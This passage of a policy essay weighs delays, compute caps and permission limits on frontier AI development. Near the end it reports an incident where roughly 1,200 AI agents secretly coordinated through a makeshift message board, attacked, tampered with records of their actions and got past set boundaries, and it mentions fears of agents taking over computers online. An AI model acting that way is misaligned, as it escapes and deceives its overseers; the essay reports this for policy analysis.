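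The same method works for the actual proposals. Gould and Bostock estimate that a 60-day waiting period would delay superintelligence by 126 days. About 21 million people die in that time, so to make up for those deaths, the delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by about 0.26 percentage points. In four months, the delay would have to remove just over a hundredth of the risk if it is 20%, but more than a quarter if it is 1%. People who agree about the benefits of AI can therefore still disagree about a short delay because they estimate the danger differently.

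Bostrom adds that a delay prolongs the dangers of existing AI, which better AI might help reduce. This worry seems stronger for hacking than for biology. According to Chan and colleagues, digital attacks and defences could both move at the speed of AI. But a biological virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and give it to one patient at a time. Faster AI could therefore help an attacker sooner than the defenders, and a slowdown would give the defenders time to build factories and stockpiles.

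### How long is it worth waiting?

Bostrom also works out the best length for a delay. Let *p* be the risk of catastrophe today and *r* the rate at which safety work reduces it. Let *m*₀ be the yearly death rate before superintelligence and *m*₁ the rate afterwards. People alive today then live longest, on average, if the delay is

*t* = (1/*r*) × ln[*p* × (*m*₀ + *r*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

or zero if the formula gives a negative number. The table applies it with three values of *m*₀.

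| Risk today | Yearly fall in that risk | Best delay at Bostrom's death rate (2.5%) | At the current death rate (0.75%) | For humanity's survival (0.1%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | A tenth | None | None | 16 years |
| 5% | Half | 7 months | 2.4 years | 5 years |
| 20% | A tenth | 8 months | 11 years | 29 years |
| 20% | Half | 2.6 years | 4.4 years | 7 years |
| 50% | A tenth | 9 years | 20 years | 38 years |
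| 50% | Half | 3.9 years | 5.7 years | 8 years |

Bostrom gets an annual death rate of 2.5% by dividing one by the 40 years that people have left. But most people alive today will die decades from now, and his own figure of 170,000 deaths a day is only about 0.75% of the population a year. Carlsmith also thinks 2.5% is too high. The lower rate is the better guide for a delay of a few years, but it is less suitable for the delays of 11 and 20 years, because the death rate among people alive today rises as they age.

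The last column shows the delay if only humanity's long-term survival matters and superintelligence would remove all other threats to it. If safety improves slowly, this change in values lengthens the delay from months to decades. If safety improves quickly, the delays in the columns differ by only a few years. Even in the last column, the delay ends before safety is certain. When the risk falls by a tenth each year, it ends once about 1% risk remains. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) similarly found that accepting a risk of a few per cent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish people should be willing to gamble more.

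Many online readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* rejected its starting point. Some pointed out that people care about their children and humanity's future as well as the length of their own lives. Others thought AI could leave people worse off than dead, for example if a few powerful people controlled it and ruled everyone else forever. Still others thought other medical advances could lengthen lives without superintelligence. Bostrom replied that he was working out what one moral view implies and did not hold that view all things considered. He agreed that progress in longevity medicine would make the best delay longer. When he introduced the paper online, he had also advised readers not to fixate on the numbers. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström called arguing for faster AI "abhorrent" in present circumstances.

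#### Should a slowdown come early or late?

Bostrom recommends that companies move quickly until they have built the system they plan to use, then pause for some months, or perhaps a few years, before using it widely. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study that system. Progress would be very rapid in the first weeks or months and still productive over the following year, after which the easy problems would run out.

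If he is right, a waiting period may give safety researchers more useful time than a compute cap. During the wait, they can study a finished model that is not yet helping to build its successor. A cap mostly postpones the model's arrival, so researchers spend the extra time studying weaker models.

*Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* argues against waiting until AI reaches human level to pause it. By then, AI will be worth so much money that companies will fight any pause. An AI system that can speed up safety research can also speed up capabilities research, and will probably be better at capabilities research. A government could partly avoid the political problem by passing a law early that takes full effect only when models reach a certain level, though companies could still lobby to repeal it.

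#### Could a short delay become permanent?

In *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause*, Barnett was uncertain whether a brief AI pause would be good or bad, but thought people should also consider the chance that it would not be brief. Barnett described how a moratorium on above-ground nuclear tests, begun in 1958, became a treaty in 1963, and noted that many countries ban human cloning. Nobody knows whether governments will ever lift these bans.

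Bostrom warns that a government might find reasons to wait a little longer each time a launch date arrives, like a swimmer who has decided to enter cold water but keeps putting it off.

Some rules could become bans more easily than others. A 90-day wait ends separately for each model, so it can't become a ban unless someone keeps extending it. A rule that requires companies to prove their models are safe could become one without any further decision, if nobody can produce the proof. Carlsmith, who supports building the ability to slow down, criticises advocates who want something like a formal proof before AI development resumes, because waiting has risks too. A law could expire on a fixed date, but a sudden end would release any overhang.

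### Who would gain power?

*Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (Associated Press, September 2026) reported that technology companies disagreed over a coordinated slowdown. In *Big AI wants to slow down AI research* (2026), EconoTimes asked whether the companies calling for one wanted a safety pause or a "strategic retreat". They could want both, because rules that slow development could also make it harder for small companies to catch up. If keeping records and paying auditors cost every developer $50 million a year, that would be 0.25% of a $20 billion research budget but 10% of a $500 million one.

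SB 27 avoids this problem by covering only developers that spend more than $1 billion a year on frontier research. But a cap can still favour the leader over a fairly large rival. Suppose the leader has 300,000 chips and uses half for research, while a challenger with 100,000 chips uses 90% for research because it has fewer customers.

| Rule | Leader's research chips | Challenger's research chips |
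|---|---|---|
| No limit | 150,000 | 90,000 |
| 15% of each company's chips | 45,000 | 15,000 |
| 45,000 chips for each company | 45,000 | 45,000 |

The percentage cap increases the leader's advantage from 1.7 times to three times, because the challenger can no longer make up for its smaller size by serving fewer customers. The fixed cap removes the advantage. A legislature that wanted to slow research without protecting the market leader should therefore prefer a fixed cap to a percentage cap.

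#### Secret models and favoured companies

Companies can also gain power by keeping their best models to themselves. Patel fears that the leading company could gain a dangerous amount of power if it used much stronger models internally than anyone else had. This is one reason he wants a model to be public before it helps build its successor. Chan and colleagues suggest that someone with privileged access to a secret model might abuse it, for example by using it to persuade key decision-makers. A rule that delayed only public release would increase this risk, because the developer, and perhaps a few government agencies, would have the model to themselves for longer.

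Governments could also abuse their powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a poorly designed rule might let a government slow down research at every company except one it favoured. This is plausible, given that in 2026 the US government made OpenAI delay a release and, in a separate dispute, threatened to compel Anthropic to supply its model to the military on the government's terms. If officials could block any model they considered too dangerous, they could approve a friendly company's safety case and reject a similar one from its rival.

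Officials would find it harder to favour particular companies under a rule that sets the same wait or the same number of chips for every large developer. If officials need discretion, the law could require them to publish their criteria beforehand and give written reasons for each decision, so that a rejected company could show a judge that a similar model had passed. Judges would have to rule quickly, though, because a ruling that takes six months is little use to a company appealing against a 60-day delay.

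Bostrom points out that a pause with an exemption for national security could push AI work from civilian companies into the military, where there is less public oversight and more interest in destructive uses. An independent inspector with security clearance could check exempt projects, but the public would have to trust the inspector.

Carlsmith worries more about international control than about domestic regulators. The US aviation regulator can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building aircraft itself, and several companies can keep competing. Countries have no neutral regulator that they all trust. Enforcing a global limit might therefore lead governments to merge AI development into one project, or to let one country police the others with overwhelming military power. Making sure nobody anywhere was secretly working on better algorithms would also require frightening amounts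 of surveillance.

These are serious objections, but a runaway research loop would concentrate power too. As Chan and colleagues argue, courts, rival companies and other countries can restrain someone only while nobody can vastly outthink them all. Some advocates of slowing down want to spread power deliberately. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project's plan from July would delay superintelligence until 2040, make AI companies more transparent and distribute power among more companies and countries. Limits on a few large developers would let the others catch up, which would improve the balance of power but require more companies to handle dangerous models safely.

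### Do developers need users to find faults?

An opinion article published by ArcaMax argued that the people who called for a pause in 2023 were wrong about how technology improves. According to the article, releasing products in small steps helps developers find problems and governments learn what to regulate. Its example is OpenAI's GPT-5, which made things up 80% less often than the earlier model o3, and neither model would exist if everyone had stopped in 2023.

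Large numbers of users help developers find rare faults. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation out of a million. If testers hold 100,000 conversations, they have less than a 10% chance of seeing the fault. If the public holds 100 million conversations a day, it will happen about 100 times on the first day. This helps only if the developer notices, which requires good monitoring and an easy way for people to report problems.

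A waiting period that covers customers as well as researchers delays customer reports about a new model until the wait ends. If the wait covers only capabilities research, the developer can collect 60 or 90 days of these reports before it uses the model for that research. A cap falls between the two, because customers get more computing power to use existing models but receive new models, with new faults, later.

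Public use can't reveal every problem, and it would reveal some too late. If someone uses a model to make a biological weapon, the developer learns about the weakness only after people have died. Customers are also unlikely to run a model as developers do. Chan and colleagues write that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI was testing roughly 1,200 agents that were supposed to work separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, used it to coordinate their attack, and tried to tamper with the records of what they had done. Everyday requests from customers, however numerous, would not have revealed that problem.

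Time for testing is therefore valuable even when customers already have the model, but only if the tests are informative. In one of Bostrom's models, a system fails a test with a probability equal to its risk of causing a catastrophe. If that risk stays constant, a system with a 10% risk passes five tests in a row 59% of the time, and one with a 20% risk does so 33% of the time. Five passes therefore less than double the odds that a system has the 10% risk rather than the 20% risk. Repeated failures are much more informative, because they quickly expose a very dangerous system. Bostrom concludes that a developer should decide how long to wait as the results come in. A fixed waiting period doesn't allow this by itself, but a regulator could treat it as a minimum and extend it after bad results.

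### Would it be better to restrict what AI may do?

Barnett holds that slowing AI would achieve little while sacrificing a lot. Other critics accept the danger but would address it differently. Luuk (2026) argues in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* that even a brilliant AI system can do little harm if it lacks the necessary knowledge and can't act. Luuk therefore wants governments and companies to restrict what AI systems are allowed to do and keep dangerous information away from them.

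Luuk, a researcher at the drug company Pfizer, tested this with a simulation of scientific discovery. An AI agent chooses among many ideas, most of them useless, and tests them one at a time. Its intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1, the chance that it picks the best idea instead of guessing. If a share *s* of the ideas are useful, it picks a useful one with probability

β + (1 − β) × *s*

If a tenth of the ideas are useful, an agent with β = 0.9 picks a useful one 91% of the time and an agent with β = 0.1 does so 19% of the time, so the more intelligent agent is 4.8 times as fast. Its speed advantage can't exceed nine times, the ratio of the two values of β, however rare useful ideas become.

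Slow experiments limit both agents. When each test took 100 times as long, as it might in a laboratory rather than on a computer, even an agent that chose perfectly needed about 95 times as long to finish. In the digital version, adding ten steps that needed authorisation reduced the more intelligent agent's advantage from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. That agent wasted little time on bad ideas, so waiting for permission took up a larger share of its total time than of the other agent's.

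The simulation assumes that intelligence can't make a test faster, which favours Luuk's conclusion. A very capable system might design a quicker experiment or find the answer in existing data. Luuk also acknowledges that the protection is weaker in purely digital work, which is a serious limitation here because nearly all AI research is digital. The agents in the Hugging Face incident also got past the boundaries OpenAI had set for them, and more capable agents will probably be better at finding gaps.

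Restricting permissions is still worthwhile, and it conflicts with slowing down less than the paper's title suggests. A waiting period also restricts what a model may do, so Luuk's results are stronger evidence against ceilings on training than against deployment speed limits. Companies also need time to build reliable boundaries. Amodei worries that within six to 12 months of September 2026, a group of more capable agents, as badly misaligned as those in the incident, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

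### What would people do with the extra time?

Amodei wants to use the time to study how current models misbehave and to improve methods for making them follow human intentions. He also wants the public to have time to debate how society should use AI. He compares doing this research on 2023 models to studying human psychology in bacteria.

Carlsmith thinks AI systems will have to do much of the safety research, because human researchers are too few and too slow. If so, a slowdown would need to leave enough computing power and access to capable models for that research. This supports exempting safety research from a waiting period, even though the exemption makes cheating easier. It also means that a total ban on new models could allow plenty of time for safety research but remove the best means of doing it.

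A delay of 126 days would make almost no difference to two other plans, which need much longer. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would first make people more intelligent, so that these enhanced researchers could solve the problem. Carlsmith expects this to take more than a decade if it relies on changing human biology. The other plan is to copy a human brain in software, but by one estimate fewer than 500 people are working directly on that.

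There is little direct evidence about how much a delay of a given length improves safety. Anthropic fixed more than 18,000 security flaws around the time it delayed a training run, so extra attention can produce useful work. But the number of fixes does not measure how much the risk of a catastrophe fell, and the company might have made many of them anyway. AI systems have also beaten human experts on one problem in safety research, which suggests that a few months with a capable model could achieve more than the same time did in the past.

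Less encouragingly, Chan and colleagues report that recent models have become harder to oversee, even though developers have had more time to work on the problem. Capabilities may have been advancing faster than safety research, in which case slowing them should help, or the research may not be working, in which case more time would achieve little. Companies could help show which explanation is right by announcing before each waiting period which problems they plan to work on and how they will measure success, then letting outside evaluators publish the results.
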